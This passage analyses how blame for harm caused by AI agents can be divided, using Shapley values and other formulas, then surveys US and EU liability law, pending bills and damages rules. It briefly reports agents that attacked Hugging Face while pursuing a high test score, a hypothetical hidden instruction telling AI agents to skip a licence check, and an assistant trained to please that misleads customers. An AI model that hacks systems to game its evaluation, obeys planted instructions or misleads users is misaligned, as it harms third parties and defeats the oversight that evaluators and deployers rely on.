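To divide the group's blameworthiness among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. It remains the usual starting point for dividing contributions among language-model agents, according to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). If v(S) is the harm that a set of parties S produces and n is the number of parties, party i's share is

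Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. This equals the party's average added harm over all the possible orders of joining.

For the sales assistant, v is the number of misleading cases per 1,000 conversations above the background rate of 4. It is 6 for the developer's training alone (D), 12 for the deployer's instruction alone (C), and 0 for the rivals alone (M). It is 48 for D and C together, 18 for D and M, 24 for C and M, and 96 for all three.

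| Order of joining | D adds | C adds | M adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D, C, M | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| D, M, C | 6 | 78 | 12 |
| C, D, M | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| C, M, D | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| M, D, C | 18 | 78 | 0 |
| M, C, D | 72 | 24 | 0 |
| **Average** | **35** | **41** | **20** |

The shares add up to 96 because every row does.

The rivals receive 20 cases, though they cause none on their own, because they make the other two factors worse. D and M together produce 18 cases, 12 more than they produce separately, and C and M together also produce 12 more. D and C together produce 30 more. Those extras and the 18 cases that D and C cause separately account for 72 of the 96 cases, so the other 24 occur only when all three factors are present. The Shapley value divides each extra equally among the parties that produce it. The rivals therefore get half of each 12 and a third of the 24, which makes 6 + 6 +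 8 = 20.

Equal division is a convention, and no experiment could show that the rivals caused 6 of the 12 cases they and the developer produce together. The argument for the convention is mathematical. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a proof by Young that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, renaming the parties doesn't change their shares, and a party's share doesn't fall when its contribution to every group is at least as large as before.

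One can reject the first condition. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. That seems right for the 24 cases that needed all three factors. But someone dividing a repair bill has to assign all of it, and equal division is at least a rule the parties can check.

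The calculation also needs an assumption about what the absent parties would do. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that absent parties would do their best to prevent the harm. In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The Shapley shares are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for it.

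The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. This is reasonable if the only question is why the car didn't brake. But if the first car had been as likely to slide as the second, its share would be 0.32, so a manufacturer could halve its responsibility by fitting worse brakes. To prevent that, the analyst would have to compare the car with a properly equipped one.

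### When one party becomes two

The Shapley value's main weakness is that the shares depend on how many parties the analyst lists. Suppose two companies make the sales assistant's model, one training a base model and the other adjusting it, and the training to please works only if both do their part. The assistant still misleads 100 customers per 1,000, but any extra harm that involved the developer is now split among one more party.

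| Source of the cases | Cases | One developer's share | Two developers' combined share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D with C | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| D with M | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| D with C and M | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | **72** | **35** | **46** |

Each model company receives 23, the deployer's share falls from 41 to 34, and the rivals' share falls from 20 to 16. The deployer's share is smaller only because its supplier is two firms instead of one.

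Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same problem in payments for training data. If two providers are both needed, each gets half. If one of them splits its data between two names, and all three sets are needed, it gets two-thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no method can give every listed party its exact Shapley value and also stop providers from gaining this way. Parties to a harm, unlike data sellers, want a smaller share, so a deployer will want to list every company that worked on the model, and the developers will prefer to appear as one.

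Splitting has the opposite effect when the parts can replace each other. If the rivals are five interchangeable companies, their combined share falls from 20 to about 5, while the developer's rises to 42 and the deployer's to 48. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) likewise reports that a player in a voting game who splits into two can gain or lose share, but can't more than double it.

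Burnat and Davidson propose grouping the names that belong together, calculating a share for each group and then dividing that share among its members. The two model companies would split 35 instead of receiving 46. In Burnat and Davidson's tests, grouping removed the gain from submitting copied data under several names, but it removed the gain from dividing up distinct data only when the system knew who owned each account. Ownership should be easier to establish for companies in a lawsuit than for anonymous data sellers. If the two model companies really are independent, though, knowing who owns them doesn't help. The analyst then has to decide whether to count companies or the choices they made, preferably before anyone has seen the shares.

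Another option, the Banzhaf index, gives equal weight to every combination of the other parties. It assigns 33 cases to the developers' side whether that side is one company or two. But across all parties, it assigns only 90 of the 96 cases when there is one developer, and only 73.5 when there are two.

### Blame for a sensible precaution

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a conflict that no choice of formula can avoid. They divide the gap between how well a group of agents performed and how well it could have performed. They prove that no method can always satisfy these four conditions:

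- The blame adds up to the whole gap (efficiency).
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame (symmetry).
- An agent that contributes nothing to the gap, alone or in combination, gets no blame (invariance).
- An agent doesn't get more blame for a choice that does at least as well, given what the others actually do (performance monotonicity).

Suppose a careless AI model costs a company $10,000 a month in errors, and a careful one would cost it nothing. The deployer can pay $10,000 for human review that catches every error.

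Without review, only the developer can reduce the loss, so invariance gives the deployer no blame. With review, the company still loses $10,000, but neither party can reduce the loss alone. A careful model wouldn't save the cost of the review, and cancelling the review would bring back the errors. The two parties are in the same position, so symmetry and efficiency give each $5,000 of the blame. But the deployer's decision didn't increase the loss, so performance monotonicity forbids any increase in its blame.

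The result is worse if the review costs $9,000, because the deployer is then right to buy it.

| Monthly figures | Without review | With review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoidable loss | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Deployer's blame, Shapley value | $500 | $4,500 |
| Deployer's blame, marginal contribution | $1,000 | $0 |
| Deployer's blame, average participation | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Total blame assigned, average participation | $7,000 | $3,000 |

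Under the Shapley value, the deployer's blame rises ninefold because it protected the company from a model that someone else built carelessly. Marginal contribution, which is what a party could have saved by changing its own conduct alone, doesn't increase the deployer's blame for taking this precaution, but with review in place it assigns no blame to the developer. Average participation, Triantafyllou and colleagues' own method, takes what each possible group could have saved, divides it equally among the members whose conduct matters, and averages over the groups. Under this method, the deployer's blame falls when it buys the review, but $6,000 of the $9,000 is then assigned to nobody.

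The researchers saw the same effect in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves, though each override carried a penalty. The Shapley value didn't give the second agent its lowest blame when it responded correctly to the first agent's behaviour. A regulator that sets penalties to encourage precautions should therefore avoid the Shapley value in cases like this, and can probably accept that some blame goes unassigned. But a method that leaves two-thirds of the blame unassigned is unsuitable for dividing a bill, which has to be paid in full.

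Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose that an agent shouldn't receive more blame merely because investigators know too little about what the agents did. In their experiments, calculating Shapley values from a best guess about the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this, but left more of the total blame unassigned as the evidence got worse.

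### A formula based on foreseeable harm

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* offers a formula for companies that build and run AI agents. A party's causal contribution, κ, is the probability of the harm in the actual run minus the probability with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. Its responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any responsibility the parties don't bear is an institutional remainder, which brings the total to 1. It falls on bodies that could have closed the gap through measures such as standards, monitoring or compensation schemes, but failed to.

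For the sales assistant, κ is 0.072 for the developer, 0.078 for the deployer and 0.048 for the rivals. If all of them could have foreseen the harm and there is no remainder, their shares are 36%, 39% and 24%. The Shapley shares are similar, at 36%, 43% and 21%.

Suppose the rivals couldn't have foreseen it. Their 24% might go to the institutions, or the developer and deployer might absorb it and end up with 48% and 52%. The formula permits either answer because it fixes the ratio between the parties but not the size of the remainder, which somebody still has to decide.

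Overlapping causes are a more serious problem, because κ fails where the but-for test does. When the exchange fills both trading agents' orders at once, κ is zero for both firms. The institutions then bear all the responsibility, even if each firm knew that its order would crash the price. The formula's "non-evasion" rule is meant to keep foreseeable contributors from escaping responsibility, but it applies only when κ is above zero. Five interchangeable rivals would escape responsibility for the same reason.

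Replacing κ with a Shapley value would give each trading firm half. But it would also give B half when the exchange rejected B's order, because either order alone would have been enough to cause the harm. The Shapley value depends only on the outcome of each combination of actions, not on how the harm actually happened. An analyst therefore has to apply a causal test first, such as NESS or the Halpern-Pearl definition, and then calculate shares only for the parties that pass.

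### Using the numbers

The shares depend on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about, so a report should give a range. These are the Shapley shares for the sales assistant under five sets of assumptions.

| Assumption | Developers | Deployer | Rivals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three parties, each factor present or absent | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| The model comes from two companies | 46 | 34 | 16 |
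| Five interchangeable rivals | 42.4 | 48.4 | 5.1 |
| Competition is part of the background | 45 | 51 | – |
| Training to please is usual practice, so the developer's baseline includes it | 0 | 60 | 30 |

The last row adds up to only 90, because the background rate is then 10 cases. The developers' share runs from 0 to 46, and most of that range comes from the baseline. A single figure of 35 would hide the main disagreement between the parties.

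A report should also show the table of outcomes behind the shares. Readers can then try another baseline, and engineers can see that removing the developer's training would prevent 72 cases, about twice its share. The table also shows how much evidence supports the shares. If each row comes from 1,000 conversations, the developer's and deployer's shares each have a margin of error of about 8 cases at the 95% level, so the difference of 6 between them could be due to chance. The table soon becomes impractical with more parties, since three need 8 rows and ten need 1,024. Analysts then have to estimate the shares from a sample of orders, which adds more error.

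Finally, a causal share does not measure blame. The rivals' share would be the same 20 cases whether they had lied about their products or simply offered customers a better price. The calculation leaves out what they knew, what they owed the shop's customers and what it would have cost them to act differently. Juries usually consider such things when they assign percentages of fault, so their percentages can differ from the causal shares without either being wrong.

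## Deciding which parties the law holds liable

A claimant usually has to prove several things besides causation, such as a breach of duty. The Shapley calculation attributes 20 of the 96 excess cases in the sales example to the rival assistants, but a court would probably not hold the companies behind them liable for any, because offering a better price breaches no duty to shoppers.

### The questions in order

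A US negligence claim raises six questions. Did the defendant owe the claimant a duty of care? Did it breach that duty? Did the breach cause the harm? Was that kind of harm foreseeable? Did somebody else's later act break the link between the breach and the harm? Does the defendant have a defence? In a product liability claim, the second question is instead whether the product was defective.

In a hypothetical case, a landlord uses an AI agent to arrange repairs and has told it to accept the lowest quote. A tenant reports a faulty boiler and says anyone will do if they can come today. The agent uses an online marketplace to hire a repairer who has no gas licence. The repair goes wrong, and carbon monoxide injures a neighbour, who sues everyone involved.

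| Question | Developer | Deployer (landlord) | User (tenant) | Platform operator (marketplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | It deals only with landlords | Hard to deny | Tenants don't vet repairers | It lists repairers and hires nobody |
| Breach or defect | The manual told landlords to check licences | It bought a reputable product and relied on it | Asking for speed isn't careless | No law made it verify licences |
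| Factual cause | The "lowest quote" instruction led to this repairer | A licensed repairer might have made the same mistake | The agent would have chosen the same repairer anyway | The repairer also advertised elsewhere |
| Foreseeability | It can't predict every use of a general agent | Nothing suggested that the agent skipped checks | A tenant can't know how the software chooses | One bad job in thousands was unpredictable |
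| Intervening act | The repairer's bad work | The repairer's bad work | The landlord's and agent's choices | The repairer's bad work |
| Defences | The landlord was at fault | The developer was at fault | Both of them were at fault | Its terms of service, and perhaps Section 230 |

The developer's argument about duty is weak here because US courts began to stop requiring a contract between a manufacturer and an injured person more than a century ago. The argument is stronger when the loss is purely financial, because US courts restrict negligence claims for such losses. A business in PocketOS's position might have to rely mostly on its contracts.

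Some courts decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a licence check costs $2 per job, 1 gas job in 100 goes to an unlicensed repairer, and 1 in 500 of those jobs causes an injury costing $1 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $20 per job, which is more than the $2 cost of the check, so someone should have paid for it.

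It is less clear who should have checked. If the landlord's check catches 95% of unlicensed repairers, the remaining expected loss is $1, and a second $2 check by the developer isn't worth its cost. The developer and the landlord can therefore each argue that they reasonably left the check to the other. A court can avoid excusing both by asking what each had reason to believe about the other. The developer's manual would be a much weaker defense if the developer's usage data showed that landlords never checked.

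According to Noema, developers are liable under current law only if they omit well-established precautions that claimants can prove would have prevented the harm. For AI models, few precautions are settled enough to serve as a standard. Hawthorne adds in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may not remove the risk, in which case a careful company owes nothing under negligence law, however much damage its agent does.

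Product liability can sometimes avoid that result. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists three kinds of defect in US law: design defects, manufacturing defects and inadequate warnings. Claimants have the easiest case with a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, because the maker's care is irrelevant. This category fits AI badly because every customer may be running an identical copy of the model. The neighbour would more likely allege a design defect, and in many states would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as an agent that can't book a gas job without a licence number.

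Courts can address some of the problems with the but-for test of factual cause. In a 1948 California case, Summers v. Tice, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who couldn't prove whose pellet had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. A claimant harmed by one of several companies' AI agents might ask a court to shift the burden of proof in the same way, but both hunters had been careless, whereas some of the companies in a chain of agents may have done nothing wrong.

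Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. No developer could predict this particular boiler and neighbour, but anyone who sells an agent that hires tradespeople can predict that it will sometimes hire an unqualified one. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the neighbour. A developer that stresses how unpredictable its model is may weaken its own position, because it is admitting that it expected the model to behave in unplanned ways.

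The repairer's bad work is also unlikely to break the causal link, because a licence check exists to prevent bad work. Deliberate wrongdoing by a third party is more likely to break it. If the repairer had hidden text in the marketplace listing that instructed AI agents to skip the licence check, the developer could argue that this trick broke the link. But developers know about hidden instructions, so a court could decide that the developer had a duty to guard against them.

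Contract terms between the developer and the landlord may settle which of them reimburses the other, but the neighbour never agreed to those terms. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as saying of such terms, "They do not bind consumers or regulators".

### Makers of components

A company that supplied only a component of a product can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the company played a substantial role in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective.

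Garcia v. Character Technologies applied this idea to a language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped develop the technology behind the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if, as Garcia alleged, it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or what Google had contributed.

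A developer that only sells access to a general model is in a better position than Google was. In the sales-assistant case, the developer's training alone raised misleading conversations from 4 to 10 per 1,000, which might count as a defect in the component. The training and the shop's sales instruction together raised them to 52. The developer could deny liability for the additional cases by attributing them to the shop, unless the developer's own engineers had helped write the instruction.

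Srinivasan argues that the doctrine assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas a coordinating agent may choose other companies' agents while it works. A court would have to decide whether the coordinating agent's developer counts as the assembler of a product whose parts it never specified. It could reasonably say yes, because the developer designed the selection method, and a method that accepts any agent offering a low price can be defective whichever agent it picks. The case against the company whose agent was chosen is weaker. That company may not have known what the finished product was, in which case it could hardly have participated in integrating its part.

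### A vendor as its customers' legal agent

Agency law deals with people and companies that act on behalf of others. An agent in this legal sense must be a person or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one.

In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. The federal laws he relied on cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 a judge in California let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Agency law normally makes the principal liable for what its agent does, but here it let Mobley sue the agent directly, which under this theory is Workday and not its software.

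The theory depends on how much of the decision the customer delegates. A vendor whose tool only sorts applications by rules the employer wrote can say that it made no decision. But suppose Workday's system passed candidates to another company's agent for a personality test. Agency law lets an agent appoint a subagent if the principal has authorised it. The employer might have given that authority in a standard contract without knowing whom Workday would appoint. If the employer gave no such authority, the testing company may not be anyone's legal agent, even though its test decided who got an interview.

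A user's permission may also not be enough to authorize an agent's actions. According to PYMNTS, a federal court granted an injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request but without Amazon's consent. The case is before the Ninth Circuit. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would require large platforms to admit agents that users choose, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't settle when such an agent can legally bind its user. A shopper whose agent bought the wrong thing could still dispute the purchase.

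### Answering for a system's words

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defences that users can check the information themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google was therefore liable for its own statements, whereas conventional search results mostly point to other people's. Section 230 makes a similar distinction in the United States.

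Air Canada lost a smaller case in 2024 after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held the airline liable because the airline had failed to take reasonable care over what it told customers, so the case is a weaker precedent for holding a careful company liable.

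Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by more than 5 trillion searches a year and calculates that Google's summaries produce 16,000 errors a second. That overstates the number of potential claims, because not every search produces a summary and most errors harm nobody. But if even a tiny fraction of these errors caused harm, there would still be many. Google may be able to reduce the number by not showing summaries for some searches, such as those about whether a named person has committed a crime.

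This doctrine works better than the others for chains of agents. If a bank's assistant repeats a false figure from another company's agent, the customer knows who gave the advice and can sue the bank. It is then up to the bank to trace the figure, which it is much better placed to do than the customer.

### Employer-style liability

An employer must generally pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this respondeat superior. Schneier proposes treating an AI agent like a human agent of whoever deploys it.

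An employer-style rule could change the outcome of the boiler case. Under ordinary negligence law, the landlord is not liable if it took reasonable care in choosing and configuring the agent. Under an employer-style rule, the court would ask whether a human property manager would have been careless to hire an unlicensed gas repairer. The manager almost certainly would have been, so the landlord would be liable. Courts have not generally adopted this approach, partly because software, unlike an employee, is not a person who can commit a legal wrong.

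Srinivasan writes that respondeat superior requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. This is too strong, because employers are also liable for acts they have forbidden if the employee was still doing the job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they were trying to score well on the test OpenAI had set. A human employee who broke the rules to finish an assignment might well still be acting within the job.

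The harder question in a chain of agents is who the employer is. When one business lends a crane and its operator to another, courts tend to ask who controlled the work when the accident happened. With software, company Z may control how its agent behaves, company Y's agent may have given it the task, and company X's customer may have wanted the result. Developers also keep some influence over an agent after a customer starts using it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an argument that developers are "shadow principals", whose lasting but hidden influence fits none of agency law's existing categories.

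### Operational Agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to assess human fault by examining how an AI system works. It starts with a case where a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the software. The user asked for something lawful and didn't supervise the copying, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool.

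Their framework would have a court look at three features of the system:

- Its goal-directedness stands in for intent.
- Its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight.
- Its safety architecture stands in for the standard of care.

The court would place these features in a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, then trace fault to developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang don't want AI to have legal personhood. They describe the framework as a legal fiction that lets courts look past the software to the human choices behind it.

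The framework gives judges a useful list of evidence to request, but it is difficult to infer a person's intent from a system's behavior. The Hugging Face agents persistently sought information about the scoring program, which is strong evidence of their goals but very little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI intended. To connect the two, an investigator would need to know how training had produced the agents' goals, which the outside inquiry wasn't allowed to examine.

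A model's predictive ability is an even less reliable stand-in for what people foresaw. A model may be able to predict that an unlicensed repair could injure someone even if neither its developer nor the landlord considered that risk. Counting the model's foresight as theirs would make people more culpable for using a more capable system. Safety architecture is the best of the three because people chose it, but courts already examine such choices when they decide whether a company was careless or a design was defective. The framework would add most where a law requires intent, as many criminal laws do, but it is also most dangerous there because a court could convict a person based on a machine's apparent purpose.

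### What the statutes change

| Law | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | A defendant can't plead that the AI caused the harm by itself | Which defendant was at fault |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and deployers answer according to their relative fault | How to measure that fault |
| EU AI Act | Which duties providers and deployers have | Whether a victim receives compensation |
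| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software pay without proof of carelessness | Financial loss alone, discrimination and business losses |

AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The landlord can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that the developer was at fault. Srinivasan complains that when three companies' systems interact, the law doesn't specify which of them loses the defence that the AI acted on its own. As the law is worded, each company loses that defence for any system it developed, modified or used. A court would have to decide whether a company "used" another company's agent if its own agent called that agent without anyone knowing.

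Under Colorado's rule, both the developer and the deployer may be at fault, and the court compares their fault. The court therefore needs evidence that the two companies hold separately, such as what the developer warned about and what the deployer changed.

The EU AI Act regulates companies before harm occurs. A provider, usually the developer, has to manage risks, document a high-risk system and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, can take on the provider's duties. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while an agent that books boiler repairs probably isn't. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone most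 of them until December 2027. The Act gives victims no general right to damages, although a breach can support their claims under other laws.

One of those laws is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Some accidents in 2028 will still fall under the 1985 rules because they will involve products placed on the market earlier. Those rules don't clearly treat software as a product. The new directive treats software as a product whether it comes on a device or over the internet, though it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it, so a developer can't defend an agent simply by showing that it was safe on its own.

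The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside the system. It could help the neighbour bring a claim if the boiler case happened in the EU.

1. Present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the developer complies but the technology is still too complex for the neighbour to prove the case without excessive difficulty, the neighbour need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

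The developer can try to rebut either presumption. The liable companies may include the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into its product, and a company that substantially modified the product. If several companies are liable, the neighbour can recover the full amount from any of them. The repairer's part in the accident wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the neighbour.

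These are strong rights for a narrow group of victims. The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It would cover a European case like Garcia's, but not PocketOS, the people whom a job ad never reached, or investors who lost money to a scam. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so such claims depend on each country's own law.

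### Lawsuits or new rules in the United States

The Trump administration has argued that the threat of lawsuits will keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that making AI's creators liable for their products was the best way to ensure safety. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack and refused to give AI companies a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

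There are good arguments for relying on liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to find risks before it releases a system. Courts can also act without waiting for Congress. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, at a Senate hearing on September 30, praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Senator Josh Hawley gave another argument for liability in 2023, saying that the companies an agency regulates usually end up controlling it.

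Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. Aviation has both liability and regulation. Litigation can take a decade or more, so a company may release several new models before a court rules on the first.

Existing law also has gaps. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult when nobody told the agent to hack anything. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to the law. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the gaps especially serious for model developers. Weil's warning is most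 convincing for companies that took reasonable care, because careless ones can already face negligence and product liability claims. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on such a theory.

Members of Congress have proposed several standards.

| Proposal | Who would be affected | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers, and sometimes deployers in their place | Liability for defective AI products |
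| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI companies | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced September 2026 | Developers and users | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Developers | Liability for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care |

The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI. Grounds for liability would include defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. In some circumstances, a deployer could be held liable in the developer's place, which would help a victim who can sue the landlord but can't easily reach a foreign software company.

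Accounts of the AI Agent Accountability Act differ on whether developers must be reckless to be liable. Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the bill, which Hawley wrote with Senator Chris Murphy, as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so it is much harder to prove than a failure to set reasonable limits. OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing the flaw it had found, which a court might consider careless but not reckless.

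*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under strict liability, a developer is liable even if no one proves it was careless, so the victim doesn't have to identify a missing precaution inside a system that only the developer understands. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear the risk of errors they couldn't have detected, which is a fair argument for moving the cost to developers.

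But if only the developer pays, the landlord has less reason to reconsider the "lowest quote" instruction. Ohm's proposal partly avoids this problem. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would hold both developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injuries or deaths connected with an AI-related cyber incident. Victims would still have to prove which system caused the harm.

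Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy, and several Republicans at the September hearing warned against falling behind China. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would limit developers' liability when licensed professionals use their products, according to PYMNTS. That limit makes some sense when a doctor can check an AI's advice, but much less when no doctor could have spotted the error.

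Proposals to override state law could undermine the administration's own approach, because most injury claims in the United States arise under state law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override them. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking such exemptions while warning that their own products could cause catastrophes. The effect would depend largely on whether an override covers only laws written for AI or also general negligence and product liability law. If it covered both and Congress put nothing in their place, the neighbour in the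 boiler case might have no claim against the developer.

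## Dividing damages among the liable parties

After deciding who is liable, a court has to work out how much each party owes based on its share of the fault, and US states do this differently. A victim can receive nearly full compensation in one state and nothing in another, even when the percentages of fault are the same.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a fictional case in which an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, an editor, who uploads it to an AI system and asks for feedback. The company that built and runs the system trains it on customers' uploads unless they opt out. Strangers get the system to reproduce long excerpts, which they post online, and the author's publisher cancels a $100,000 deal. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the editor, 30% to the company and 10% to the author, who forgot his publisher's advice to send a view-only link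 instead of the file.

### The victim's own fault

Comparative negligence reduces the author's award by his share of the fault, to $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland and a few other states still use, any fault of his own bars him from recovering damages. Many states reduce the award in proportion to his fault but bar recovery once his fault reaches a threshold.

| Victim's fault | Reduction only | Bar at 50% | Bar at 51% | Contributory negligence |
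|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The one-point difference between the 50% and 51% bars matters because a jury that thinks the victim and one defendant were equally careless will probably split the fault in half. The victim would then recover $50,000 under the 51% bar and nothing under the 50% bar.

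### When a defendant can't pay or can't be found

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the editor owes $60,000 and the company $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the author can collect the whole $90,000 from either one, and whoever pays can then seek the other's share. If both have the money, they pay the same amounts in the end under either rule. If the editor has none, his $60,000 share falls on the author under several liability and on the company under joint and several liability.

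| Rule | Company pays | Author's uncompensated loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability only from 51% fault | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Editor's share reallocated by fault | $75,000 | $25,000 |

The 51% threshold doesn't help the author here, because it makes the editor liable for everything and he can't pay. If the jury had instead assigned 51% of the fault to the company and 39% to the editor, the company would owe $90,000. At 50% and 40%, it would owe $50,000 unless the state sets its threshold at 50%, so one percentage point of fault can change what the company owes by $40,000.

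Reallocation treats the insolvent editor as if he had never taken part. The company and the author were at fault in a ratio of 30 to 10, so they bear 75% and 25% of the loss. In 1983, a California appeals court used this method to raise the remaining parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. This seems a fair compromise, because a faultless victim loses nothing through somebody else's insolvency.

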